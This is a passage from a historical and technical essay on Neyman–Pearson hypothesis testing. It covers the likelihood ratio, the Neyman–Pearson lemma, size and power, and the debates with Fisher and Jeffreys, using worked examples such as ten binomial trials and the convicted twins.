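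This Bayesian can also accept their point about alternatives, as long as the alternatives are on the list, because Bayes' theorem already compares each hypothesis with all the others. The Bayesian would not reject a hypothesis merely because it makes the data improbable, and would reject the standard deviation of 100 in the sample of eight for the same reason Neyman and Pearson did.

The limits of a thousand and a million are exact numbers, and an investigator with vague knowledge may find them as hard to justify as a single prior. Wider limits may make the range of results too wide to be useful. Also, no range of priors over normal populations allows for litter-mates or a misread scale. The investigator could add these possibilities, but only after thinking of them and working out how probable they make the data. Neyman and Pearson's warning about final verdicts therefore applies to imprecise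 posteriors as well as exact ones, and to their own tests for the same reason.

### Likelihood as a guide

The refusal also conflicted with the view of Fisher, who would soon call likelihood a numerical measure of rational belief. Yet Neyman and Pearson were closer to him on this point in 1928 than they ever were later. They had "little doubt" that likelihood would help an investigator reach a final judgment, and said that hesitation about accepting a hypothesis should grow with the likelihood of its rivals. When they explained why they integrated the likelihood, they wrote that if likelihood is a useful criterion, it would itself provide "a measure of the confidence to be placed in an hypothesis". They objected only that its scale was inconvenient.

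Neyman and Pearson wanted the investigator to weigh "the numerical verdict of likelihood" against vaguer expectations and judge when the evidence for an alternative had become convincing. Likelihood therefore plays roughly the same role as the likelihood ratio in Bayes' theorem, which represents what the data contribute. But the investigator combines it with prior knowledge by judgment instead of multiplication, so two people with the same data and similar knowledge may reach different conclusions without either making an identifiable mistake.

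Neyman and Pearson used both likelihood and probability. They ranked the possible samples by the ratio of the hypothesis's likelihood to the highest likelihood available, then calculated the probability that a true hypothesis would produce a ratio as low as the one observed. Without this probability, they said, an investigator could not tell how often the test would reject true hypotheses. They published tables of it for samples of 3 to 50 observations from a normal population.

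Pearson described the procedure in 1947, in a passage that Mayo (2019) quotes in *History and Philosophy of Statistical Testing*. The statistician first lists the possible results, then orders them so that each step makes us "more and more inclined" to reject the hypothesis in favour of its alternatives, and only then attaches probabilities. In 1928 Neyman and Pearson used the likelihood ratio to order the results. In their papers from 1933 onwards, they fixed the probability first, although Pearson maintained that the statistician still needed a principle for ordering the results before using that probability.

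Birnbaum (1977) points out that Neyman and Pearson's joint papers use the words "decide" and "decision" often from 1928 onwards. In 1928 the decision was still a judgment about whether a hypothesis was true, which an investigator could make with more or less confidence. By 1933 they were looking for rules of behaviour, and Neyman went further in a 1950 textbook. Lehmann (1995) recounts in *Neyman's Statistical Philosophy* that Neyman wrote there that accepting a hypothesis means only deciding to take one action rather than another, and does not require anyone to believe it.

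## Critical regions and the two kinds of error

In 1928 Neyman and Pearson ranked samples by the likelihood ratio because it gave sensible results in various simple cases. In *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), they admitted that they had been "handling a tool not fully understood". This time they began by asking what a test should achieve and derived the likelihood ratio from the answer. Fisher (1932), in *Referee's report by Ronald Aylmer Fisher*, recommended that the Royal Society publish the paper and called it a considerable advance.

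### Whether any test can be efficient

According to Lehmann (1992), in *Introduction to Neyman and Pearson (1933)*, nineteenth-century investigators chose the quantities they tested on intuitive grounds. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand thought this made the whole practice unsound, and he called such calculations "a delusion and an abuse". His example was the Pleiades, a group of stars that look closer together than chance would suggest. An investigator could measure their closeness by the smallest circle that contains them, by the largest angle between any two of them, or in other ways. Each measure is improbably small, and Bertrand saw no reason to prefer one.

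Émile Borel, another French mathematician, replied that the method could work if the investigator chose a feature that was in some way remarkable and chose it before seeing the data. Many features can look striking once the data are known. Mayo (2018), in *Deconstructing the N-P versus Fisher Debates*, quotes both men and Neyman's later statement that Borel's two conditions had inspired the theory. Pearson told Neyman that they had reached the same view independently because they were "serious humane thinkers".

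Neyman and Pearson thought that Bertrand and Borel were answering different questions. They sided with Bertrand on whether one particular group of stars belongs together. They argued that however improbable the grouping is by chance, this alone is no evidence for another cause, because any exact angle between two stars has a probability of zero. They concluded that no test based on probability can "by itself provide any valuable evidence" about whether a particular hypothesis is true. In a footnote, they made an exception for cases where the answer is certain, such as when someone asks whether a bag contains a black ball and then finds one in it.

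In 1965 the philosopher Ian Hacking took this passage to mean that "there is no alternative to certainty and ignorance". Isaac Levi, also a philosopher, objected that Neyman and Pearson allowed intermediate positions when an investigator has legitimate prior probabilities. Neyman and Pearson's argument supports a narrower conclusion than Hacking's, namely that a small probability under one hypothesis is not evidence against that hypothesis. The argument does not apply to likelihood ratios, which compare the probabilities under two hypotheses.

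Neyman and Pearson then proposed that investigators, instead of hoping to learn whether each hypothesis is true, look for rules of behaviour which ensure that "in the long run of experience, we shall not be too often wrong". One such rule is to calculate some quantity from the data and reject the hypothesis whenever the quantity exceeds a fixed limit. The rule gives no assurance about any single case, but it may be possible to prove that it rejects true hypotheses no more than once in a hundred times and rejects false ones often enough. In this sense, Neyman and Pearson agreed with Borel that efficient tests exist.

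A companion paper, *The testing of statistical hypotheses in relation to probabilities a priori* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933), gave the example of inspecting samples in mass production, where people have to apply tests routinely and mistakes cost money. In the 1950s, statisticians argued bitterly over whether scientists should treat their own tests this way.

### Critical regions, size and power

A test divides the possible samples into two sets. If the sample is in the critical region, the investigator rejects the hypothesis. Otherwise the investigator accepts it or remains in doubt. The ten trials have 1,024 possible samples, one for each sequence of successes and failures. If the investigator rejects p = 0.5 after eight or more successes, the critical region contains 56 of these samples.

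An investigator who rejects a true hypothesis makes an error of the first kind, and one who accepts a false hypothesis makes an error of the second kind. Neyman and Pearson compared the choice between these risks to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should require for a conviction. If the court requires more votes, it will convict fewer innocent people but acquit more guilty ones. Which mistake is worse depends on things like the punishment and how dangerous the released criminals are. They said that mathematical theory can show how to control and minimize the two risks, but that the investigator must decide how to balance them.

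The size of a test is the probability that it rejects the tested hypothesis if that hypothesis is true. Its power against an alternative is the probability that it does so if the alternative is true. Lehmann (2011), in *The Neyman-Pearson Theory*, notes that the technical term "power" first appears in the companion paper.

An investigator can always reduce the size by shrinking the critical region. Neyman and Pearson regarded all regions of the same size as equally good at avoiding wrong rejections, since if an error is unavoidable "it does not matter on which sample we make it". They therefore fixed the size and looked for the region of that size with the greatest power against a given alternative, which they called the best critical region. In his 1956 reply to Fisher, Neyman still maintained that a purely probabilistic theory of tests was impossible without considering alternatives and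 both kinds of error.

### Why the likelihood ratio gives the best region

Statisticians now call the central result of the 1933 paper the Neyman–Pearson lemma. It applies when the tested hypothesis and the alternative are both simple. Each possible sample is ranked by the ratio of its probability under the alternative to its probability under the tested hypothesis. The critical region consists of the samples with the highest ratios, with enough included to reach the chosen size. The lemma states that no other region of this size has greater power.

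To prove it, let c be the ratio at which the process stops, R the resulting region, and S any other region of the same size.

1. Set aside the samples that R and S share, since they contribute equally to the power of both.
2. Let A be the samples that are only in R, and B the samples that are only in S. Because R and S have the same size, A and B have the same probability under the tested hypothesis. Call this probability q.
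3. Every sample in A has a ratio of at least c, so the probability of A under the alternative is at least c × q.
4. Every sample in B is outside R and has a ratio of at most c, so the probability of B under the alternative is at most c × q.
5. A is therefore at least as probable as B under the alternative. Adding back the shared samples, R has at least as much power as S.

In the ten trials, the tested hypothesis is p = 0.5 and the alternative is p = 0.8. Rejecting at eight, nine or ten successes has a size of 56/1024, or 0.055. Rejecting at two, nine or ten successes instead has the same size, because two successes, like eight, can occur in 45 orders. But if p is 0.8, the probability of eight successes is 0.302 and that of two is 0.00007, so the change reduces the power from 0.68 to 0.38.

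In his 1934 paper on likelihood, Fisher explained the lemma by swapping groups of samples between the inside and outside of the critical region, in a passage that the blog post *Happy Birthday R.A. Fisher* reprints. Suppose that one group inside the region is less probable under the alternative than another group outside it, and no less probable under the tested hypothesis. Swapping the two groups makes the test more powerful, so the most powerful test is the one for which no such swap is possible.

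### Two rules for the ten trials

Each additional success in the ten trials multiplies the likelihood ratio by four. The best critical regions against p = 0.8 therefore contain the samples with the most successes, and the investigator only has to choose the minimum number of successes for a sample to be included.

| Reject p = 0.5 at this many successes or more | Likelihood ratio at the limit, 0.8 against 0.5 | Size | Power if p is 0.8 |
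|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 0.001 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 27 | 0.011 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 6.9 | 0.055 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 1.7 | 0.172 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.377 | 0.97 |

An investigator who is willing to reject true hypotheses at most 5 per cent of the time needs nine successes to reject p = 0.5, because rejecting at eight or more has a size of 0.055. After eight successes this investigator accepts p = 0.5, while a colleague who tolerates 6 per cent rejects it. Both have the same data and the same likelihood ratio of 6.9, and both are using a best critical region. Moving the cutoff from eight to nine reduces the risk of a wrong rejection from 5.5 to 1.1 per cent, but raises the risk of a wrong acceptance from 32 to 62 per cent.

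The lemma does not determine which of them is right. A Bayesian would choose the limit from the prior odds and how serious each error would be. In the companion paper, Neyman and Pearson looked instead for statements that hold whatever the prior probabilities are, and some statements about error rates do. Suppose an investigator applies the rule of eight to many populations, and p is 0.5 in some of them and 0.8 in the rest. Whatever the mix, the investigator will be wrong in between 5.5 and 32 per cent of cases in the long run. With the rule of nine, the range is 1.1 to 62 per cent. The exact rate within each range depends on the mix, which the investigator usually does not know.

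### Choosing what to measure

The lemma also offers an answer to Bertrand's question about which feature of the data to use. In one of the 1933 examples, five observations come from a normal population with a known mean. The hypothesis gives a value for the standard deviation, and the alternatives are larger values. Neyman and Pearson showed that the best critical region depends on the average squared distance of the observations from the known mean. They thought people had probably often used the sample variance, which is based on squared distances from the sample's own mean. The table compares the two tests at a size of 0.01.

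| True standard deviation | Wrong acceptances, best region | Wrong acceptances, sample variance |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the hypothetical value | 42 per cent | 49 per cent |
| Three times the hypothetical value | 11 per cent | 17 per cent |

The sample variance does worse because it does not depend on where the sample is centred. Five observations that are close together but far from the known mean are a sign of a large standard deviation, which a test based on the sample variance would miss.

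When a hypothesis is composite, Neyman and Pearson required the test to have the same size for every value of the parameter that the hypothesis leaves open. Student's test meets this requirement for a hypothesis about the mean of a normal population, because it uses the ratio of the error in the sample mean to the spread of the sample. Doubling the population's standard deviation doubles the average size of both and leaves the distribution of the ratio unchanged.

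Neyman and Pearson could find the best region of this kind only under certain mathematical conditions, and they thanked Fisher for pointing out one they had forgotten to state. Where the conditions held, the best tests were often familiar ones. Student's test is best against all larger means, or against all smaller ones if its direction is reversed. Fisher's tests for comparing the means or variances of two normal samples are also best when the alternatives lie in one direction.

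However, a test whose size is the same for every standard deviation treats values that the investigator considers absurd the same as plausible ones. Student's test is the best available to someone who knows nothing about the standard deviation, but in the 1928 example of the ten skulls the investigator did know something about it.

### When no region is best against every alternative

If the alternatives to p = 0.5 are all larger values, an extra success raises the likelihood ratio whichever of them is true. The ratio therefore ranks the samples in the same order for every alternative, so the rule of eight is the best test of its size against every larger p. Its power is 0.17 if p is 0.6, 0.38 if p is 0.7 and 0.93 if p is 0.9. Neyman and Pearson said that in such cases even precise knowledge of the prior probabilities of the alternatives could not improve the test. The low power at 0.6 may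 not matter much. In the companion paper they asked how serious it is to accept a hypothesis that is only slightly wrong.

If p may also be smaller than 0.5, no single region is best.

| Reject p = 0.5 if the number of successes is | Power if p is 0.2 | Size | Power if p is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 0.0001 | 0.055 | 0.68 |
| 2 or fewer | 0.68 | 0.055 | 0.0001 |
| 0, 1, 9 or 10 | 0.38 | 0.021 | 0.38 |
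| 0 to 2, or 8 to 10 | 0.68 | 0.109 | 0.68 |

The last row also describes someone who looks at the results before deciding which alternative to test, checking for a large p after eight successes and a small p after two. This person claims a size of 0.055 each time, but the probability of rejecting p = 0.5 when it is true is actually 0.109. Pearson and a colleague, C. Chandra Sekar, called the general habit "a dangerous practice" in 1936. Mayo quotes them comparing a statistician who does not know the alternatives to a carpenter who sets out for an unknown job with only one tool. A general-purpose tool is less sensitive than a specialized one, but the specialized one may be useless for the job.

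Neyman (1957), in *Concept of Power in Agricultural Experimentation*, gives an example where the investigator has a real choice of critical region. The hypothesis is that a chemical which reduces the chance of conception has no cumulative effect, meaning that the chance is the same in every period of treatment. The alternatives are that the chance differs between periods, and perhaps decreases steadily. An investigator who expects a steady decrease can concentrate the critical region on samples that show such a decrease. The critical region of a test for every kind of difference must also cover many other patterns, so the test will miss a steady decrease more often.

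In 1933 Neyman and Pearson found no critical region that was best against every alternative to the hypothesis that a normal population has a particular mean and a particular standard deviation. A sample with an unusually small spread is a reason to reject the hypothesis if the alternative is a smaller standard deviation, but not if it is a larger one. As a compromise, they recommended ranking samples by their 1928 likelihood ratio, which compares the tested hypothesis with the best-fitting alternative. The resulting region includes part of the best region against each alternative. They called it a good critical region but admitted that it lacked the "unique status" of a best one.

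Neyman and Pearson also allowed that prior probabilities might matter, since an investigator who thinks some alternatives more probable could choose a region with more power against them. But priors are seldom exact enough for this. They said that vague expectations should count in the investigator's verdict, but that nobody could build them into the test to produce "a single probability measure". They had also refused in 1928 to reduce confidence to one number. In the 1933 paper they still write of accepting or rejecting hypotheses "with varying degrees of confidence", although its mathematics does not measure that confidence.

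### Pearson's paradox and Fisher's reply

In the discussion of Fisher's 1934 lecture, Pearson suggested that statisticians were too ready to assume that significance levels need no explanation. He imagined three observations from a normal population and the hypothesis that its variance is 1, when it might be larger or smaller. The usual test rejected the hypothesis if the sample variance was in the lowest or highest 1 per cent of its distribution under that hypothesis. This test rejects with probability 0.020 if the variance is 1, but with probability 0.015 if the variance is 0.75, so the investigator is more likely to reject the hypothesis when it is true than when it is false in this way.

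With three observations the calculation is short. If the true variance is v, the sample variance is below the lower limit with probability

1 − 0.99^(1/v),

and above the upper limit with probability

0.01^(1/v).

The probabilities of a very small and a very large sample variance are both 0.0100 when the population variance v is 1. When v is 0.75, they are 0.0133 and 0.0022, so their total falls from 0.0200 to 0.0155. The total is below 0.0200 for every v between 0.5 and 1, and is lowest at 0.75, the value Pearson chose.

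Fisher called the paradox "an entertaining one" and said that the difficulty arose solely from Pearson's own approach. If Pearson wanted a test that rejects the hypothesis more often when any alternative is true than when the hypothesis is true, Fisher said, he should place the limits where the distribution curve of the logarithm of the sample's standard deviation has equal heights. He should keep the equal areas if he wanted to reject the true value as too large just as often as he rejected it as too small.

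The logarithm helps because a change in the population's variance moves this curve sideways without altering its shape. A small shift adds probability beyond one limit and removes it beyond the other, and each change is proportional to the curve's height at that limit. If the heights are equal, the two changes cancel, and the probability of rejection is lowest when the hypothesis is true. For three observations, Fisher's limits leave 1.7 per cent of the distribution below the lower one and 0.3 per cent above the upper one. The test rejects the hypothesis with probability 0.020 if the variance is 1 and 0.023 if it is 0.75.

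Fisher's limits remove the paradox in Pearson's example, but to choose them he had to consider how often the test rejects when an alternative is true, which is its power. He thereby conceded Pearson's general point that a choice of limits needs this kind of reason.

Equal heights also mean equal likelihoods. At both of Fisher's limits, the likelihood that the variance is 1, calculated from the sample variance alone, is 0.046 times the likelihood of the best-fitting variance. For the usual test, this ratio is 0.027 at the lower limit and 0.125 at the upper limit. The usual test therefore rejects some samples with a large variance while accepting some with a small variance that are less favourable to the hypothesis.

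But the likelihood ratio that Neyman and Pearson used in 1928 does not pass Pearson's test either. It uses the likelihood of the whole sample, with the unknown mean set to its best-fitting value. With three observations and a size of 0.020, nearly all of the critical region is at the lower end, and if the true variance is 1.5, the test rejects with probability only 0.015. Both versions rank samples by likelihood and differ only in how they treat the unknown mean. Choosing the better one for this purpose requires comparing their error rates, because the likelihoods alone do not settle it.

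### Likelihood as a way of ordering samples

Fisher regarded the lemma as a consequence of his own theory. In the ten trials, the number of successes is a sufficient statistic, and every best critical region depends on it alone. Fisher considered this inevitable, since a sufficient statistic contains all the sample's information about the parameter. He was surprised that Neyman and Pearson had written that testing hypotheses "cannot be treated as a problem in estimation". He was right that the test should use the number of successes, but an investigator cannot work out from its sufficiency alone whether to reject p = 0.5 for high numbers, low numbers or both, or where to place the limit.

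Neyman and Pearson discussed the connection in a paper on sufficient statistics and most powerful tests that they submitted to the Royal Society. One referee favoured publication and another opposed it. In *Referee's report by Edmund Taylor Whittaker*, the mathematician Whittaker (1935) agreed with the unfavourable report, especially about sarcastic comments. The society did not publish the paper.

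Pearson explained what likelihood does in a test when he discussed Fisher's example of the convicted twins. Fisher had added the probabilities of two, one and no convictions among the non-identical twins. Students often asked Pearson why three terms were added when only one result had occurred. He answered that as the number of convictions among the non-identical twins falls, the hypothesis that identical twins are more prone to conviction becomes more likely compared with the hypothesis of no difference. At some point an investigator will feel inclined to reject the hypothesis of no difference. The sum of the probabilities from that point onwards measures the risk of rejecting it when it is true. The test therefore uses likelihood to rank results by how extreme they are, and probability to measure the risk of acting on them.

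A best critical region can even include samples that favour neither hypothesis. Neyman and Pearson considered populations whose values are spread evenly over an interval of known length. Suppose a single observation is drawn from a population that runs from 0 to 1 under the tested hypothesis and from 0.3 to 1.3 under the alternative. An observation above 1 refutes the tested hypothesis, and one below 0.3 refutes the alternative. Between 0.3 and 1 the likelihood ratio is 1, so an observation there favours neither.

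A test that rejects the tested hypothesis only when the observation is above 1 has a size of zero and a power of 0.30. Rejecting above 0.95 raises the size to 0.05 and the power to 0.35, and no other region of that size has greater power against this alternative. An investigator using this second test rejects the tested hypothesis after observing 0.97. But both hypotheses make that observation equally probable, so it gives no reason to believe the alternative more strongly than before.

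An acceptance can be just as poor a guide to belief. Eight successes in ten favour p = 0.8 over p = 0.5 by 6.9 to 1, yet the rule of nine leads us to accept p = 0.5. Neyman later warned against reading such a result as support, in a passage quoted in *Distinguishing tests of statistical hypotheses and tests of significance* (2017). When a test has little chance of detecting a departure from the hypothesis, he wrote, its failure to reject "cannot be reasonably considered as anything like a confirmation". The rule of nine fails to detect a p of 0.8 in 62 per cent of samples. Neyman added that greater power would have made the situation "radically different", so he too was willing to use an error rate to judge how much confidence a result deserves.

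## How a critical region differs from a Bayesian conclusion

A Bayesian who has to choose between p = 0.5 and p = 0.8 also arrives at a critical region, of the same form as those Neyman and Pearson recommended. The two approaches differ in how they set the region's limit. The Bayesian also gets a probability for each hypothesis given the data, which no critical region provides.

### Where the Bayesian puts the limit

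Suppose that wrongly rejecting p = 0.5 costs an amount a, that wrongly accepting it costs b, and that a correct decision costs nothing. Once the data D are in, rejecting p = 0.5 has an expected cost of a × P(0.5 | D), and accepting it has an expected cost of b × P(0.8 | D). The Bayesian rejects when accepting would cost more:

b × P(0.8 | D) > a × P(0.5 | D).

By Bayes' theorem, each posterior probability is proportional to the prior probability multiplied by the probability of the data. Substituting these products and rearranging gives

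P(D | 0.8) / P(D | 0.5) > [P(0.5) / P(0.8)] × (a / b).

The Bayesian rejects p = 0.5 when the likelihood ratio exceeds the prior odds on 0.5 multiplied by the relative loss from the two errors. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best critical region also consists of the samples whose likelihood ratio exceeds some limit, but the size of the test determines that limit.

The two calculations are closer than this comparison suggests. To find the best region, Neyman and Pearson minimized

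size − k × power,

and described k as a constant to be determined afterwards, from the chosen size. The Bayesian's expected cost before seeing the data is

P(0.5) × a × size + P(0.8) × b × (1 − power).

If we divide by P(0.5) × a and drop a term that is the same for every region, we get Neyman and Pearson's expression, with k equal to [P(0.8) × b] / [P(0.5) × a]. The Bayesian starts with k and finds the size afterwards. Textbooks now often treat the two rules together. For example, Dudley (2003), in *Decision Theory and Testing Simple Hypotheses*, introduces the lemma in a chapter on decision theory.

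If the two errors are equally serious, the Bayesian wants the rule with the fewest errors overall. The table gives the percentage of wrong decisions for the ten trials.

| Reject p = 0.5 at this many successes or more | Wrong decisions, even prior odds | Wrong decisions, prior odds of 9 to 1 for 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20.5 | 34.3 |
| 7 | 14.6 | 16.7 |
| 8 | 18.8 | 8.1 |
| 9 | 31.7 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 44.7 | 9.0 |

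With even prior odds, the Bayesian rejects the hypothesis when the likelihood ratio exceeds 1. Seven successes are enough, since they give a ratio of 1.7. If the prior odds are 9 to 1 in favor of the hypothesis, the ratio must exceed 9. Eight successes give a ratio of only 6.9, so the Bayesian needs at least nine to reject.

The test of size 0.055 rejects at eight or more and matches neither. It is the right rule for a Bayesian whose prior odds, multiplied by the ratio of the harm of a wrong rejection to that of a wrong acceptance, are between 1.7 and 6.9. For example, someone with even prior odds who thinks a wrong rejection is three times as bad as a wrong acceptance would choose it. An investigator who chooses the test for its size need not hold any such opinion, but one who disagrees with every combination of priors and harms in that range has a reason to choose a different size.

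The limit determines what to do, but the Bayesian also knows how strongly to believe each hypothesis. With even prior odds, seven successes give p = 0.8 a posterior probability of 0.63, while ten give it 0.99. Under the rule of seven, both results lead to the same rejection. The size and power are also the same, because they describe the rule before anyone has seen the data.

### Whether exact priors could improve the test

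When the alternatives to p = 0.5 are all larger values, for each size a single critical region is best against all of them. Neyman and Pearson wrote that in such cases, even with precise information about the prior probabilities of the alternatives, "we could not obtain any improved test".

A Bayesian who has prior probabilities for the alternatives judges critical regions of a fixed size by their average power, weighting each alternative by its probability. If one of these regions has the greatest power against every alternative, it also has the greatest average power, whatever the weights.

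But the priors still affect which size to choose. Suppose the odds between p = 0.5 and all its alternatives together are even, and the two errors are equally serious. All that varies is how the Bayesian divides the prior probability among the alternatives.

| Value of p if it is not 0.5 | Bayesian rejects from | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0.6 | 6 successes | 0.377 |
| 0.6 or 0.9, equally probable | 7 successes | 0.172 |
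| Certainly 0.9 | 8 successes | 0.055 |

All three rules are best critical regions against every larger p, so a Bayesian can always choose a test from Neyman and Pearson's family. The priors determine which one. An investigator can use them to choose the size of the test, but not after settling on 0.055.

Their remark also covers only the priors of the alternatives, not the prior probability of the tested hypothesis, which moved the limit from seven successes to nine in the earlier example. The 1933 result is therefore a strong guide to what to measure, since no prior would make a Bayesian replace the number of successes with some other feature of the ten trials. Neyman and Pearson said only that the balance between the two errors, which determines how many successes to demand, "must be left to the investigator".

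In choosing a critical region, Neyman and Pearson treated all wrong rejections as equally bad, whichever sample led to them. In a footnote they allowed that this may be wrong if people intend to use the accepted samples and discard the rejected ones, as a factory might, but they said the problem would then no longer be one of simply discriminating between hypotheses.

### Guarantees that hold for every prior

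In their companion paper of 1933, Neyman and Pearson considered investigators who do not know the prior probabilities. They asked what such an investigator can say that "would not be modified by any change in the probabilities a priori".

One candidate is an upper limit on the overall error rate. Whatever the mix of populations with p = 0.5 and p = 0.8, a rule's overall error rate cannot exceed the larger of its two error rates. That limit is 32 per cent for the rule of eight, 62 per cent for the rule of nine and only 17 per cent for the rule of seven. An investigator who knows nothing about the mix and wants the lowest guaranteed rate would choose the rule of seven. One who knows something about the mix may do better with another rule. If nine populations in ten have p = 0.5, the rule of seven gives 16.7 per cent wrong decisions, more than twice as many as the rule of nine.

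The guarantee is much weaker if p can be any value above 0.5. When p is 0.501, the rule of eight accepts 0.5 in about 94 per cent of samples. A larger critical region would reduce this figure, but it would also reject p = 0.5 more often when it is true. For alternatives this close, the two error rates add up to almost one, so at least one must be about one-half or more.

Neyman and Pearson considered dropping the alternatives that differ only slightly from the tested hypothesis, since accepting the hypothesis when one of these is true may not be serious enough to count as an error. They thought the limit on the chance of error might then be much less than one-half, though they were not sure that a region with all the properties they wanted would exist. In the ten trials, an investigator who cares only about values of 0.6 or more can use the rule of six, which is wrong at most 38 per cent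 of the time. Considering only values of 0.8 or more brings the limit back down to 17 per cent.

Not knowing the priors weakens comparisons between tests less than it weakens limits on the error rate. If two tests have the same size and one is more powerful against every alternative, that test leads to fewer errors whatever the priors are. The converse also holds, because a test that is less powerful against even one alternative will do worse if that alternative has all the prior probability. Neyman and Pearson noted that one of their definitions of a good test amounts to being better in this sense than every equivalent test.

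These guarantees do not cover how often rejections are wrong, which an investigator is likely to ask after rejecting a hypothesis. Under the rule of eight, about 7 per cent of rejections are mistaken if half the populations have p = 0.5, and 42 per cent are mistaken if nine in ten do. The size is 5.5 per cent in both cases, because it is the proportion of true hypotheses that are rejected, not the proportion of rejections that are mistaken. Size and power alone are not enough to calculate the proportion of mistaken rejections. With only these two hypotheses, that proportion is the average posterior probability of p = 0.5 among the samples that lead to rejection.

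### The convicted twins

At the meeting in December 1934, several people interpreted the same small table differently. Fisher had taken it from Lange's study of criminals with a twin of the same sex.

| | Twin convicted | Twin not convicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Non-identical | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| Total | 12 | 18 | 30 |

Fisher proposed blotting out the four numbers in the body of the table and keeping the totals. He argued that if the totals alone give no information about whether the two groups differ, the investigator need only consider how probable each way of filling in the table is, given those totals. There are 13 ways, with anything from 0 to 12 convictions among the non-identical twins. If every twin has the same chance p of conviction, then p enters the probability of each table only through the factor p¹²(1 − p)¹⁸. This factor is the same for all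 13 tables, so it cancels and the investigator doesn't need to know p.

Of 6,653,325 equally probable cases, 1 has no convictions among the non-identical twins, 102 have one and 2,992 have two. These total 3,095 cases, or about 1 in 2,150, which is the result of Fisher's test.

Fisher then applied the same calculation to hypotheses on which the two groups differ in their ratio of convicted to unconvicted twins. At the 1 per cent level, the data contradict any hypothesis on which this ratio is less than 2.08 times as high among the identical twins as among the fraternal twins. At the 5 per cent level, the figure is 3.5. He pointed out that these were results of significance tests and not probability statements about the ratio.

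Major Greenwood, the president of the society, asked what was wrong with a more obvious method. A student might take p to be 12/30, the value that best suits the hypothesis, and then multiply the chance of ten or more convictions among 13 twins by the chance of two or fewer among 17. The product is about 1 in 10,400. Fisher replied that the student had added a claim about the value of p to the hypothesis. He also said that the probabilities given to the rejected and accepted cases would not add to one. The product leaves out some tables that are more lopsided, such as 13 convictions out of 13 and 3 out of 17, so it understates how often a disparity this large would arise.

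For Pearson, the sum of the three terms measured the risk of rejecting a true hypothesis. With the same totals, someone who had decided beforehand to keep this risk below 1 per cent would reject the hypothesis if three or fewer of the non-identical twins had been convicted. The size of that test is 0.006 whether the number turns out to be three, two or none, whereas Fisher's figure would change with the number.

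Jeffreys wanted a posterior probability. He gave even prior odds to the two proportions being equal and being different. If they are equal, the common value has a uniform prior, and if they differ, each has its own uniform prior. His answer follows from Fisher's numbers in three steps:

1. If the proportions differ, each of the 14 possible counts for the identical twins is equally probable, and so is each of the 18 for the non-identical twins. The observed pair has probability 1/(14 × 18), or 1/252.
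2. If the proportions are equal, each total from 0 to 30 convictions is equally probable, so a total of 12 has probability 1/31. Given that total, the observed split has Fisher's probability of 2,992 in 6,653,325, or 1 in 2,224. The product is about 1 in 68,900.
3. Dividing the second result by the first gives odds of about 1 to 274 on equality.

Jeffreys thus multiplied the probability of the observed table by 252/31, or about 8.1. This makes equality more credible than Fisher's figure might suggest, because the rival hypothesis does not predict this exact table very well either. Given the totals, the observed table is at most about 830 times as probable under any difference between the groups as it is under equality. Starting from even prior odds, the table therefore cannot justify odds of 2,150 to 1 against equality, however the investigator spreads the prior over the alternatives.

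Two weeks after the meeting, Jeffreys submitted a paper in which he defended the even prior odds that Fisher had mocked. In *Some Tests of Significance, Treated by the Theory of Probability* (1935), he argued that when someone asks a question and gives no further information, the alternatives in the question start out equally probable. He insisted that this was only a formal way of saying "we do not know", and that it expressed no opinion about how often two real populations have equal proportions.

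Fisher's scorn is partly justified. It is hard to see why someone who asks whether two proportions are equal should give exact equality a probability of one-half, and few people who know anything about twins would do so. But the choice of prior affects the conclusion from this table less than Fisher's reply implied. Jeffreys noted that when the priors are unequal, his ratio becomes the factor by which the data multiply the prior odds. Someone who began at 9 to 1 for equality would end at about 30 to 1 against it, and someone who began at 99 to 1 for it would still end at almost 3 to 1 against.

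The prior over the alternatives matters too, and Fisher did not attack it. If an investigator is sure that any difference must mean more convictions among identical twins, half of the possible pairs of proportions are ruled out, and the odds against equality roughly double, to about 550 to 1.

### Results that did not occur

Jeffreys also objected to counting tables more extreme than the observed one. Once the difference between the groups is known exactly, he wrote, the possibility of a greater difference "seems irrelevant", yet greater differences make up most of the probability in Fisher's test.

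The second half of this complaint is wrong for the twins. The two more extreme tables account for 103 of the 3,095 cases, or about 3 per cent, and leaving them out changes the probability from 1 in 2,150 to 1 in 2,224. For a continuous measurement, however, any exact value has a probability of zero, so the whole tail probability comes from other values. In principle, if the extra terms are irrelevant, they should not count at all, whatever their share of the total.

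In his 1939 textbook, Jeffreys made the complaint as a joke, saying that a hypothesis that may well be true is rejected because it did not predict results that never happened. The blog post *Sir Harold Jeffreys’ (tail area) one-liner* (2016) defends significance tests on the grounds that including the tail makes rejection harder, because the probability of the observed result and the probability of everything beyond it must both be small. This refutes the suggestion that investigators reject hypotheses because of larger differences that did not occur. The twins example supports this, since adding the two extreme tables slightly raised Fisher's figure.

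A tail area may be more cautious than the probability of one exact result and still be far smaller than any reasonable posterior probability, so its caution does not show that it measures belief. For the twins, Fisher's tail area is about 0.0005, while Jeffreys' odds give equality a posterior probability of 0.0036. Both are small enough to lead most people to the same conclusion. With larger samples, a small tail area can count against a hypothesis that has a high posterior probability.

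### The same significance in a larger sample

In his 1935 paper, Jeffreys imagined two samples of equal size, each with as many successes as failures. The odds that the two populations have the same proportion of successes rise with the amount of data, from 5.6 to 1 with 100 observations in each sample to 178 to 1 with 100,000.

A difference between the samples has to offset these odds before it counts against equality. In units of its standard error, the difference must reach about 1.6 with 40 observations per sample, 1.9 with 100 and 3.2 with 100,000. A test using these limits would have a size of about 11 per cent in the smallest samples and 0.1 per cent in the largest. Jeffreys concluded that no constant multiple of the standard error can mark where a difference becomes significant. But he was more struck by how little the multiple varied, and said that the usual two or three standard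 errors were about right for ordinary numbers of observations.

The British statistician Dennis Lindley showed in *A Statistical Paradox* (1957) that a result can be significant at the 5 per cent level while the hypothesis it counts against has a posterior probability of 95 per cent. Statisticians call this disagreement Lindley's paradox or the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox.

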